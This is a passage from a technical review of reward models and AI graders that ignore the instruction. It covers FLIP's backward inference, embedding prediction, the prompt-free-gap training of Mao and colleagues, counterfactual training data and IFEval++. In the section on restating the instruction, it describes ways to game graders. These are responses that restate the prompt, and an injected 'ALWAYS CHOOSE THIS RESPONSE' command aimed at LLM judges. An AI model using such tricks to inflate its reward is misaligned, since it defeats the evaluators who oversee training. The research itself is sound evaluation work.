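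The method is still somewhat sensitive to constraints, though. The researchers also used FLIP to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check. The share of responses that met every requirement rose from 54.0% without selection to 62.5%. This may be because the responses came from a fairly weak model, so some may have gone wrong in ways that also changed the apparent topic or task.

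Larger models are better at guessing the instruction, but they are also better judges. With six models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP averaged 70.3% on Focus, compared with 47.3% for the best judging method. Judging was ahead on factuality, by 32.9% to 27.9%, and on maths, by 36.1% to 26.3%. With large commercial models, FLIP's advantage on Focus almost disappears. FLIP scored 77.7% and judging 76.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, 75.0% and 73.4% with GPT-4.1, and 75.2% and 73.5% with GPT-4.1 mini. Each difference is about eight of the 495 items and could easily be chance.

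The paper attributes the pattern to small models being better at writing than at judging, since FLIP replaces a judging task with a writing task. A majority vote over FLIP and the three judging methods supports this explanation. It averaged 20.4% across the four sets, compared with 34.5% for FLIP alone, so the small judges' verdicts mostly added errors.

FLIP's results with commercial models are still well below the 98.4% that the best Skywork reward model reached on Focus, probably in part because FLIP scores each guess by counting the words it shares with the real instruction. In the item about the atomic bomb, the model guessed from the right response that the user wanted a balanced analysis with reasons for and against. From a wrong response, it guessed that the user wanted an overview of how American public opinion shifted. A reader could immediately match the first guess to the real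 instruction, but the two F1 scores were close, at 0.341 and 0.318. The guesses are also useful to read, since a request that appears only in the guess points to something the response added, and one that appears only in the real instruction points to something it may have left out.

A developer who has a suitable trained reward model should use it, as the paper advises. Even a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters scores 79.5% on Focus and 40.0% on Precise Instruction Following. FLIP is for cases with no preference data to train on.

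### Training a chatbot to be guessable

The researchers also used FLIP to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model wrote eight responses to each of 12,000 real user prompts, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The table compares the results of training with rewards from FLIP and from a judge, using a Qwen3 model of either size. IFBench is similar to IFEval but harder, and the average also includes three tests of reasoning, science and maths.

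| Source of reward | IFEval | IFBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 75.4 | 18.8 | 62.3 |
| Judge, 1.7B | 78.0 | 19.5 | 63.5 |
| FLIP, 1.7B | 81.3 | 20.5 | 64.6 |
| Judge, 4B | 78.2 | 19.6 | 64.1 |
| FLIP, 4B | 78.6 | 20.1 | 64.9 |

FLIP beat the judge in every column, by about one point on average. The rise on IFEval with the 1.7-billion-parameter model is the most surprising result, because FLIP is near chance on Precise Instruction Following. But the rise was much smaller with the larger model, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. The small judge also improved the chatbot on IFEval, even though it chose the right response on only 13.1% of Precise Instruction Following items when it scored responses one at a time. Better instruction following after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward detects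 whether a response followed the instruction.

### Restating the instruction

A response can make its instruction easy to guess by repeating it. If FLIP skipped the guess and counted the words that the response shares with the instruction, a response that only copied the instruction would get a perfect score. When the researchers used this cruder reward to choose among 16 responses on IFEval, it gave 52.3%, slightly worse than no selection. On a set of questions about people's everyday interests, the quality of the chosen responses fell steadily as the number of candidates grew, while with FLIP it rose.

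Guessing first helps because the guesser reads the whole response, but a restatement of the instruction is still a strong clue. Given the response "The three primary colours in the subtractive model are red, green and blue", a guesser would very likely write the subtractive question, and FLIP would reward a wrong answer. This also weakens the paper's claim that FLIP picks up factual errors because they change the guess. In its example, the question is which animal symbolises the United States, and a response of pandas leads to a guess about China. That works only if the response doesn't mention the United States. Many ordinary answers begin by repeating the key words of the question, and an honest mistake in such an answer would leave the guess unchanged.

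The first of the paper's three replies is that restatement is fairly rare and easy to detect. In the researchers' own count on IFBench, however, the chatbot repeated the full prompt word for word in 5.3% of responses before training with FLIP, repeated part of it in 29.3% and paraphrased it in 34.3%. A program can easily detect copying, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

The second reply is that responses that begin with the instruction are often good. This may be true, but long and tidy responses are often good too, and graders tend to overrate them for that reason.

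The third and strongest reply is that the guesser does not simply copy a restated instruction, because its guess still depends on the rest of the response. To test this, the researchers took a wrong response from each item and inserted text designed to raise its score. They used commands such as "ALWAYS CHOOSE THIS RESPONSE" against judges and a paraphrase of the real instruction against FLIP. Accuracy fell, but FLIP remained the most accurate method at every model size. However, FLIP started well ahead, so it could stay ahead even after a substantial fall. The inserted text was also a single fixed attempt, whereas a chatbot in training can try thousands of variations and keep those that raise its score.

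Training with FLIP as the reward did not teach the chatbot to restate the instruction more. After 400 steps, full copying had dropped to 2.3% and partial copying to 20.3%, while paraphrasing was almost unchanged at 35.3%. This is good evidence that restatement is not the first exploit a model learns. Restatement could still be a problem in longer training, or when a developer uses FLIP to choose among responses that already differ in how much they restate.

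### Predicting the prompt's embedding

Lu and colleagues avoid words altogether. Their method, CARP, predicts the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents the prompt internally. They take a response, convert it into a sparse list of features of which only 192 are active, and apply a simple linear formula, the decoder, to get a predicted embedding. The semantic alignment score is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one:

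s(x, y) = ‖predicted embedding from y − actual embedding of x‖²

Despite the name, a lower score means better alignment.

The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. Responses to the same prompt should share a subject but differ in length, tone and flattery, so a decoder that has to predict the same embedding from all four should learn to ignore those differences. Lu and colleagues prove a version of this under the assumption that style is independent of the prompt and averages out. In practice, style does depend on the prompt, since models answer coding questions with code blocks and medical questions with warnings. Habits that all the writers share would not average out either.

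The decoder was tested on 300 responses that people had preferred, each paired with a version that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer or more flattering without changing the facts. When the decoder was trained on several responses per prompt, the original had the lower score in 87.7% of pairs. With one response per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, and using 80,000 prompts with one response each raised it only to 83.3%. Several responses to the same prompt therefore helped more than the same number of responses to different prompts.

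This shows that the score penalises padding and flattery, which is useful, but it does not test compliance, because both versions answer the same question with the same facts. In one pair, on whether tacos are a Mexican dish, the original answer scores 0.7713 and the gushing rewrite 0.7767. Both repeat the dubious claim that tacos are called burritos in some places.

The second test compared the responses people had preferred with the ones they had rejected. The decoder gave the preferred response the lower score in 48.7% of pairs, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues regard this as a good result, because a score that just reproduced human preferences would add nothing to a reward model trained on them and would bring in the same biases. They think the score instead measures the link between the response and the prompt.

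The other reading is that the score doesn't measure most of what people value in a response. In the 100 maths pairs, the preferred solution is correct and the rejected one is not, and the decoder favoured the correct one 47 times. Both solutions attempt the same problem, so a measure of topic can barely distinguish them, and a signal that is independent of correctness cannot detect errors. The two readings disagree about an alternative version of the decoder, which used the response's ordinary embedding instead of the sparse features. It favoured the preferred response 60.0% of the time and the original over the rewrite 74.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues count this version as worse on both tests, because they want the first figure to be near 50%. Someone who wanted a grader that could work alone would see the 60.0% as an improvement.

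The two readings agree on the practical point, which is that the score can only supplement a reward model. Lu and colleagues use it that way. They add the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, s⁺ and s⁻, to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻ + k(s⁺ − s⁻)),

where k sets the strength of the effect. To see what this does, write G = R + ks. The loss is then the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for G, so training pushes G towards what an ordinary reward model would have learned. The new reward is therefore the ordinary reward minus k times the semantic alignment score. In the three-part description of scores used earlier, this leaves the points for generic quality where they are and adds a penalty that depends on how well the response matches the prompt.

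Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83% with a 9-billion-parameter model and from 72.46% to 74.54% with a 2-billion-parameter model. Lu and colleagues chose k by comparing results on RewardBench, so the gains may be slightly overstated. A rival method, which retrains the reward model on altered preference data, reached 85.93% with the larger model and 75.51% with the smaller one.

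The larger model's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 68.9% on Chat Hard and from 82.9% to 89.9% on reasoning, but fell by between one and two points on ordinary chat and on safety. Given the decoder's result on the maths pairs, the gain on reasoning is unlikely to come from recognising correct solutions. It more likely comes from the reward model relying less on length and style. When choosing between longer and shorter versions of the same answer, the ordinary model split roughly 75 to 25, and the new model 52 to 48.

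The test most like answering a similar instruction compares a long answer that stays on the subject with a long answer that drifts slightly off it. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic answer higher 50.0% of the time, and the new model did so 64.2% of the time. The new model therefore does better on the problem the method is meant to solve, but it still scored the drifting answer higher in more than a third of cases. Lu and colleagues also warn that false answers may score well if they are on topic.

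### Scoring the real instruction instead of a guess

FLIP loses information by reducing the response to one guess at the instruction. The alternative is to estimate the probability of the real instruction given the response. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) used this probability to choose among several responses, with language models that work backwards from response to instruction. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to read text from right to left, so that they predict a question from its answer. They combined this backward probability with the usual forward one to choose among solutions to maths problems, and report gains of up to 6.6% on one competition and 15% on another.

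Yin and colleagues also explain why the backward direction can be easier. If H measures uncertainty, then

H(response | prompt) − H(prompt | response) = H(response) − H(prompt).

Responses are usually longer and more varied than prompts, so the right side is positive, and there is less uncertainty about the prompt given the response than about the response given the prompt. This is an average over all prompts and responses, so it does not guarantee that the backward probability will separate two similar solutions to the same problem.

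The clearest results come from image generation. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, take an image that a model has generated from a prompt and show it to a second model that can read both images and text. They ask the second model to describe the image, but they don't let it write anything. They measure how probable it finds each token of the original prompt:

reward = average over t of log p(token t of the prompt | image, earlier tokens)

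If the prompt mentions three red cups and the image has two, "three" becomes less probable and the reward drops. Many words in a prompt are predictable whatever the image shows, but they add about the same amount to the reward of every image made from that prompt. Training compares those images with each other, so the amount these words add cancels out.

The reward improved two strong image generators. A Gemini model compared images from before and after training on how well they followed 2,000 detailed prompts. For one generator, Z-Image, it preferred the trained version 61.5% of the time and the original 34.7%. For the other, the figures were 53.3% and 37.0%. The second model had written the training prompts itself, by describing real images, and these test prompts came from the same source. But Z-Image also improved on GenEval, a public test with quite different prompts, where its overall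 score rose from 0.75 to 0.82. It got better at the fine details on which FLIP does poorly:

| GenEval task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right number of objects | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Right positions | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Right attributes on the right objects | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the same second model gave each image a score. Training with those scores did not help. The judge preferred the trained version 28.0% of the time and the original 31.3%, with ties for the rest. The second model had often given the same score to every image made from a prompt, which left no differences to learn from. The same model produced the successful reward, so it could evidently identify what was in the images well enough, and the difference came from how it was asked.

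One reason for the contrast with FLIP is that every detail of the real prompt counts, including details that a model guessing the prompt would leave out. The other is that image prompts suit the method unusually well, because they describe the desired image and almost every word corresponds to something visible. Text constraints such as "fewer than 50 words" or "do not mention the price" describe a response only indirectly, and a model may assign them about the same low probability whether or not the response complies. The image results therefore don't establish that the same reward would catch broken constraints in text. Restating the prompt could be a problem with images too, since an image generator could in principle write parts of the prompt into the picture.

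*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test that doesn't require access to a model's probabilities, which not every developer has. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads another model's reasoning along with ten candidate prompts, and picks the prompt that the reasoning was responding to. This avoids FLIP's trouble with wording, because the grader doesn't have to phrase the instruction itself. The grader only needs to recognise the topic if the other nine prompts are about unrelated subjects, but it has to find a distinguishing detail if they are similar instructions, such as the additive and subtractive colour questions. Even then, if a response is labelled as being about subtractive colours, the grader will pick the subtractive question whichever colours the response names.

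## Can graders be trained to depend on the instruction?

Backward inference works around graders that neglect the instruction. Another approach is to train the grader so that its scores depend more on the instruction.

### Why ordinary training allows neglect

A preference dataset usually shows each pair of responses under only one prompt because, as Mao and colleagues point out, the number of possible responses is vastly larger than any dataset. Suppose one item has a request for a pancake recipe, a recipe that raters preferred and one they rejected. A reward model can get this item right by learning which recipe suits the request better, or by learning that the first recipe beats the second under any prompt. Both reduce the training loss equally, because no other item shows the same two recipes under a different prompt.

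Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add in *RRM* that both responses in a pair are normally on topic. Relevance therefore rarely distinguishes them, but length often does.

Mao and colleagues looked for this neglect in QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, using two datasets from its own training. They measured the reward gap, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, first under the real prompt and then under random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred near their original values. A grader that relied on the prompt should have had much smaller gaps once both responses were off topic. Leniency can't explain the result, because both scores in a gap come from the same prompt.

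Some of the remaining gap may be reasonable, since a clear paragraph is arguably better than a garbled one even when neither answers the question. The model had also trained on these pairs and may have partly memorised them, so the effect could be weaker on new responses.

### Separating the prompt-free part of a gap

Mao and colleagues treat each reward gap between two responses as the sum of a prompt-free gap, which is the same under every prompt, and a prompt-related gap, which changes with the prompt. They show that the obvious estimate of the prompt-free gap, the difference between the two responses' average scores over many prompts, can fail. Suppose one response scores a million under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, while the other scores 0 under those rare prompts and 1 under the rest. The averages favour the first response by about 999 points, although the second scores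 higher under 99.9% of prompts.

Their solution is to average preferences instead of points. The prompt-free gap is the number d for which

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − d) = 1/2,

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Once d has been subtracted, the grader favours neither response on average, so any preference that remains must come from the particular prompt. Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory. They require the prompt-related preference to share no information with the prompt-free one, and among the solutions they choose the one that leaves the prompt-related preference as informative as possible. In the example with the million-point score, d is about −1, which correctly favours the second response.

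A binary search finds d without training another model. The left side of the equation falls steadily as d rises, so the search can repeatedly halve a range that contains d. Suppose the preferred response leads by 3 points under the real prompt and by 1 point under every other prompt, and the real prompt gets half the weight. At d = 0 the average probability is about 0.84, which is above 0.5, so d must be higher. At d = 2 the remaining gaps are 1 and −1, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and an average of exactly 0.5. The prompt-free gap is therefore 2 points, and the prompt-related gap under the real prompt is 1 point.

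The prompt-free gap depends on each prompt's weight, which ideally reflects how likely that prompt was to produce the two responses. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others. In the example, the prompt-free gap would be about 1.2 points if the real prompt's weight were 10% instead of 50%, and the full 3 points if it were 100%. This gap is therefore more useful for ranking training pairs than for measuring how far a grader ignores the prompt.

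### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues rank training pairs by their prompt-free gap, the part of the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses that doesn't depend on the prompt. Ordinary training widens the total gap but doesn't control which part grows. If a pair's prompt-free gap is negative, growth in either part helps, because the model either learns more from the prompt or loses a bias against the preferred response. If the prompt-free gap is already large and positive, more training on that pair may only strengthen a preference unrelated to the prompt.

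The algorithm therefore trains on pairs with small or negative prompt-free gaps and returns the others to the dataset for a limited number of later attempts. It recalculates the gaps during training because an unhelpful pair may become useful as the model changes.

Mao and colleagues first tested this by training a reward model with 1 billion parameters on a deliberately flawed dataset, in which the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the model quickly learned to prefer longer responses. The new rule raised its average on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 78.0% to 86.8%, but on Chat Hard, the set that includes responses to neighbouring instructions, it rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model still chose the wrong response in most Chat Hard pairs.

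The second experiment comes closer to comparing instructions. For some training pairs, the researchers added a copy with one more sentence in the prompt and the preference reversed. If raters had preferred the longer response, the new sentence asked for a response "as short as possible", and the shorter response became the preferred one. If they had preferred the shorter response, the new sentence asked for the longest possible response. A model can learn both preferences only by using the prompt, because the two responses are the same in the original and the copy.

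Ordinary training on this mixture gave a RewardBench average of 46.4%, compared with 52.0% without the reversed copies. Training on the mixture with the new rule gave 51.6%, which is almost a full recovery. Plots in the paper suggest that the model learned both versions through the prompt-related part of its reward. But Mao and colleagues also explain that the rule gave priority to the original pairs, which are harder to learn, so some of the recovery could come from training less on the reversed copies. RewardBench also doesn't test whether the model would obey the added sentence.

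In training on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the rule raised the RewardBench average from 0.72 to 0.82 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.66 to 0.75 for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages over three training runs. The larger model improved most on safety, from 0.67 to 0.81, and on reasoning, from 0.78 to 0.89. Its Chat Hard score rose from 0.50 to 0.59, which is a useful gain, but it still made many errors.

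Mao and colleagues warn that real rewards may not be the sum of a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part. Their estimates of the two parts may then be inaccurate, so they don't use the prompt-related part directly as a score. They also simulated a reward that multiplies length by fit instead of adding them. Most pairs in which the preferred response was shorter still had the smaller estimated prompt-free gaps, so the rule would still have favoured the right pairs for training.

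### Adding comparisons to the training data

Mao and colleagues choose among existing pairs. Three other methods create new pairs, and they differ in what they change.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, create preference pairs in which the rejected response answers a similar instruction instead of the given one. A language model first answers a real user's instruction. It then writes a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" and gives a good answer to it. The first answer becomes the preferred response to the original instruction, and the second becomes the rejected one. Because the same model writes both answers, they should be of similar general quality. The method also doesn't need people to label the responses.

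The researchers used about 20,000 such pairs to train an LLM judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For each pair, they sampled 15 written judgements and kept one with the right verdict, or discarded the pair if there were none. They trained the judge on the judgements they kept and repeated the process with the improved judge, for a total of five rounds.

This design still shows each pair of responses under only one instruction. If the rejected answers share a feature, perhaps because the model wrote them after seeing the first answer, the judge could learn to spot it instead of comparing each response with the instruction. Adding the same two responses under the modified instruction, with the preference reversed, would make this shortcut useless.

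RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, borrows responses from other prompts. It matches each training example with two others chosen at random, which gives one prompt and six responses. Three rules supply the labels:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the human preference stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie.

The second rule keeps the prompt fixed and compares a relevant response with an irrelevant one. The third directly addresses the weakness in ordinary training, because it can reuse both responses from another example and change only the prompt. A model that has learned to prefer one of the two responses under any prompt will then get that item wrong.

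The rules create 14 new comparisons per example, many of them very easy. Liu and colleagues therefore scored half of the new comparisons with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the original 700,000 pairs, these made 2.4 million training items.

CROME, from Srivastava and colleagues, makes more specific changes. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The question and, as far as possible, the rest of the answer stay the same, so the reward model should learn to respond to that quality. CROME also puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In one example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century play appear under a question about computer cables.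 Neither answers the question, so the reward model should not prefer the better-written one.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after each training method. The methods start from different models and data, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | What stays the same | What changes | Chat Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Instruction | Which instruction the rejected response answers | 58.9 → 84.2 | 75.4 → 88.3 |
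| RRM | Prompt, or both responses for some ties | Relevance of one response, or the prompt | 51.5 → 65.6 | 80.6 → 84.2 |
| CROME | Question, or both answers for ties | One quality of the answer, or the question | 63.6 → 72.3 | 81.2 → 87.8 |

Self-Taught Evaluators has by far the largest gain on Chat Hard, and it is the only one of the three that deliberately uses neighbouring instructions. A judge trained from the same starting model on about 10,000 human-labelled examples reached 70.0% on that set. But Chat Hard includes LLMBar pairs that Zeng and colleagues made in almost the same way as the Self-Taught Evaluators training pairs, so part of the test closely resembled the training data. The self-taught judge's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

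RRM's gain came with a drop in its reasoning score, from 94.6% to 90.6%. But it improved chatbot training when Liu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, then trained a chatbot on those pairs. With RRM, the average response fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the increase came from comparing relevant responses with irrelevant ones.

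Liu and colleagues also planted a false clue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase to random candidates and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary model chose responses with the phrase more often than RRM did. RRM's training did not specify which phrase to ignore, an advantage over methods that correct for one known bias. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that borrowing responses from other prompts is effective.

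Training on irrelevant responses does less to remove a preference for length. Srivastava and colleagues selected RewardBench pairs in which the right response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Accuracy on these pairs was 63.5% with ordinary training, 67.7% with RRM and 83.2% with CROME. CROME may do better partly because its rewritten answers teach the model that an answer can improve without getting longer. It also benefits from what the rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, has learned about good answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the trained reward model scored about 3 points higher on RewardBench than Gemini itself.

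Mao and colleagues argue that RRM's invented pairs can interfere with real human preferences, whereas their own method uses mismatched prompts to measure the reward model but never trains on them. In their comparison using the 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary training averaged 0.72 on RewardBench, RRM 0.77, and their method 0.82. The result fits their argument but does not establish it, because RRM and their method differ in several other ways.

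Some newer methods leave the prompt unchanged. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt and the rejected response fixed and vary the preferred response's surface features, such as formatting or wordiness. Training then gives less weight to pairs whose reward gap shifts a lot. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), the developer names a bias, such as length, format or sycophancy, and training penalises the reward model for carrying information about it. Both methods can weaken a preference for polished responses, but neither trains the reward model on the same response under two different instructions. A reward model could therefore lose its bias towards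 length and still accept the cyan, magenta and yellow answer to the question about additive colours.

### Training the chatbot on both comparisons

Developers can also skip the grader and train the chatbot itself to tell similar instructions apart. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, do this with pairs of instructions that differ slightly in their constraints and need quite different responses. With A and B for the instructions and a and b for their responses, there are two matched combinations and two mismatched ones. The method makes the matched group more probable than the mismatched group:

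p(matched group preferred) = σ(R(A, a) + R(B, b) − R(A, b) − R(B, a)).

The expression inside the brackets is the four-score sum from earlier, used as a training target instead of a test. R is calculated from how much more probable the chatbot makes a response than it did before this training, rather than by a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs, calculates reward the same way. The calculation leaves an unknown constant for each instruction, but the four-score sum cancels it along with generic quality. The chatbot can therefore improve on this target only by linking each response more closely to its own instruction.

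The target also has the sum's weakness. The invented grader described earlier had a sum of 4 even though it preferred the wrong answer to the subtractive question. A sum of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98%, so training would do little to correct that mistake. A response comparison on the subtractive question alone would give the right answer a probability of only 27%, so training on it would correct the mistake much more strongly. Combining the two targets might therefore work better than using the sum alone.

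Zhang and colleagues built their training data from about 119,000 instructions with an average of more than four constraints each. They report that their method beat DPO by 2.18% on their own test set and by 2.83% on three outside benchmarks of instruction following. It beat supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates good responses, by 8.15% and 5.91% respectively. Most of the gain over supervised fine-tuning therefore came from learning from preferences, and a smaller part came from comparing instructions.

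*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) extends the idea from two instructions to a larger set and needs no preference labels. Its method, SAMI, combines each user query with several constitutions, which are short lists of principles for the response. One constitution might require brief answers and another detailed ones. SAMI puts the model's scores for each response under each constitution in a square grid, where the diagonal cells pair each response with its matching constitution. It then trains the model to favour the diagonal over the other cells. When this training compares one response's scores across constitutions, it amounts to raising the posterior probability of the right constitution, with equal priors.

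*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) compared SAMI with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 judged which model's responses followed the stated principles better, and SAMI beat DPO 57.5% of the time. SAMI also beat supervised fine-tuning 58.2% of the time, while DPO did so 56.5% of the time. These leads are small and depend on how accurately GPT-4 judged whether a response followed its principles. The researchers first tried generating the training data with the model they were training, but switched to a stronger one. This suggests that SAMI needs training responses that already differ according to their principles, since a model can't learn to match responses to principles if the responses are all much the same.

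### Whether the gains carry over to new alterations

A developer can't train a grader on every possible neighbouring instruction, so it matters whether a grader trained on some alterations also detects others. The best evidence comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who trained RRM, CROME and an ordinary reward model from the same starting point and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows accuracy on the two sets most relevant to compliance, where guessing gives 25%.

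| Training | Focus | Precise Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 37.5 |
| CROME | 73.9 | 31.9 |

Both methods greatly improved scores on Focus. RRM borrowed responses from random prompts and CROME paired answers with irrelevant questions, whereas the wrong responses in Focus answer slightly altered versions of the prompt. Training on unrelated prompts and responses therefore also helps graders with closer mismatches. The best Skywork reward model still scores far higher on Focus, so this training is not enough for top results.

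The gains show little sign of extending to precise constraints. The set is small, so RRM's improvement amounts to about six items and CROME's decline to about three, and either could be chance. A response that leaves out a required emoji is still on topic, so training with borrowed responses or irrelevant questions doesn't teach a reward model to check for the emoji. CROME's rewritten answers could in principle teach this, but only if the model that lists the important qualities includes that constraint.

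Wang and colleagues used the same method to make training pairs from reasoning instructions and from coding instructions, then trained separate copies of the same starting judge on each set. Reasoning pairs raised accuracy on Chat Hard from 58.9% to 70.6%, while coding pairs lowered it to 55.9%. Building the rejected response from a modified instruction was evidently not enough by itself to improve the judge, and the subject of the instructions mattered a great deal.

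The same comparison shows that a gain in a different area need not come from learning to compare instructions. Accuracy on safety rose from 69.2% to 84.2% with the reasoning pairs, but it also rose to 85.3% with the coding pairs and to 79.4% with pairs of right and wrong maths solutions, so practice at judging seems to help with safety whatever the pairs contain.

IOPO still outperformed DPO on the three outside benchmarks. But those benchmarks also consist of instructions with several constraints, and IOPO's training data cover 26 categories of constraint, so many of the test constraints were probably of kinds seen in training. The result is better evidence that the training works on new instructions than that it works on new kinds of constraint.

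It also matters whether training carries over to new kinds of changes that should not affect the score. CROME's training did not include the alterations in *reWordBench*, such as paraphrases and odd punctuation, but it reached 73.1% accuracy on them, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training. It improved on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration and lost 31 points on one. An average can hide a failure that large, so developers should report each kind of alteration separately.

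A more direct test would leave some kinds of alteration out of training. For example, a developer could train a grader on instructions with changed topics, then test it on instructions with a changed number, a changed format or an added "not". Repeating this with different kinds left out would show which ones a grader can learn from the others and which need their own examples.

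## How often do models answer the more familiar instruction?

The models that write responses can confuse similar instructions too. If a popular puzzle appeared many times in a model's training data, the model may give the original answer even when the user has changed the puzzle. Testers check for this by giving the model both versions.

### A high score on one wording

IFEval, the program-checked benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts that ask for ordinary writing, such as blog posts and poems, and add constraints of 25 types, such as a minimum number of words. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.54 constraints per prompt and criticizes some as easy to measure but irrelevant to real use, such as a limit on the number of words in capitals. The programs check only the constraints, so a post on the wrong subject can pass if it meets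 them.

Scores have risen quickly. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 48.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters, which ranked second among models of that size. In late 2025, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues) reported 95.9% for GPT-5, a much larger model, counting a response as right only if it met every constraint.

However, IFEval tests each task with only one wording and one set of numbers. Dong and colleagues took 48 of its prompts that specify a length and varied the number from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though any response within 600 words is also within 610.

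They then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each IFEval prompt, three of each kind:

- Rewordings ask for the same thing in other words.
- Additions include one more harmless requirement, which the programs do not check.
- Changes alter the constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If the constraint has nothing to adjust, the task changes instead.

Rewordings are paraphrases, while additions and changes are neighbouring instructions. One language model wrote the variants, and another screened them with the checking programs' code in its prompt. When the researchers planted errors in 3,000 variants, the screening model detected 2,997.

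The reliable@k measure gives a model one point for a group of k prompts only if it passes all k. A model that passes 9 of the 10 prompts in every group has an average accuracy of 90% but a reliable@10 of zero. A model that passes all 10 prompts in 90% of the groups and none in the rest scores 90% on both measures.

The table shows five of the 46 models that Dong and colleagues tested.

| Model | IFEval | reliable@10 on IFEval++ |
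|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 was the most reliable model, yet in 17.5% of groups it passed the original prompt and failed at least one of the nine variants. This could happen even if the variants were no harder than the originals. If its accuracy had stayed at 95.9% across all the prompts, its reliable@10 could have been anywhere from 59%, with every failure in a different group, to 95.9%, with every prompt failing in each failed group. The actual figure, 78.4%, is near the middle of that range. The result does show that GPT-5's failures are spread over many tasks, so a user who rewords or adjusts a request that worked may well run into one.

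Comparing the three kinds of variant helps separate the effect of new meaning from the effect of new wording. GPT-5 passed the original but failed at least one of three rewordings in 5.5% of groups, compared with 7.2% for changes and 9.4% for additions. So it failed only slightly more often when the constraint changed than when it was reworded without changing its meaning. The gap was much wider for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at 3.2% for rewordings and 11.5% for changes.

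Even the failures on reworded prompts may partly be due to chance, because each prompt got only one response. A useful control would be to run the original prompt ten times with random sampling and count how often at least one response fails.

IFEval++ also doesn't record which instruction a failed response satisfies. A tester could easily find out by running the original prompt's checking program on the response as well. Suppose the original prompt asks for at least 400 words, the variant asks for around 450, and the model writes 700. The response fails the variant's check but passes the original one. One such case is weak evidence, since many lengths would pass the original check. If failed responses satisfied the original constraint much more often than other constraints of the same type, the model would probably be answering the more familiar original prompt. That is plausible for IFEval,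 whose prompts have been public since 2023.

Dong and colleagues made small models somewhat more reliable. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other variants of IFEval prompts steadily raised its reliable@10, while training it on general instructions slightly lowered it. Best-of-N selection, with the checking program as the grader, worked best. Qwen3-4B with three tries per prompt outperformed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with one. But this selection method needs a program that can check the requirement, and models are poor at predicting their own failures. When the researchers asked two small models how confident they were of following a prompt, the answers predicted success little better than guessing.

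### Instructions that run against training

People who write training examples usually aim for correct, tidy responses, so a model may learn to give them even when the user asks for something else. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The table shows the eight types of instruction and the English scores of two models that reasoned before answering.

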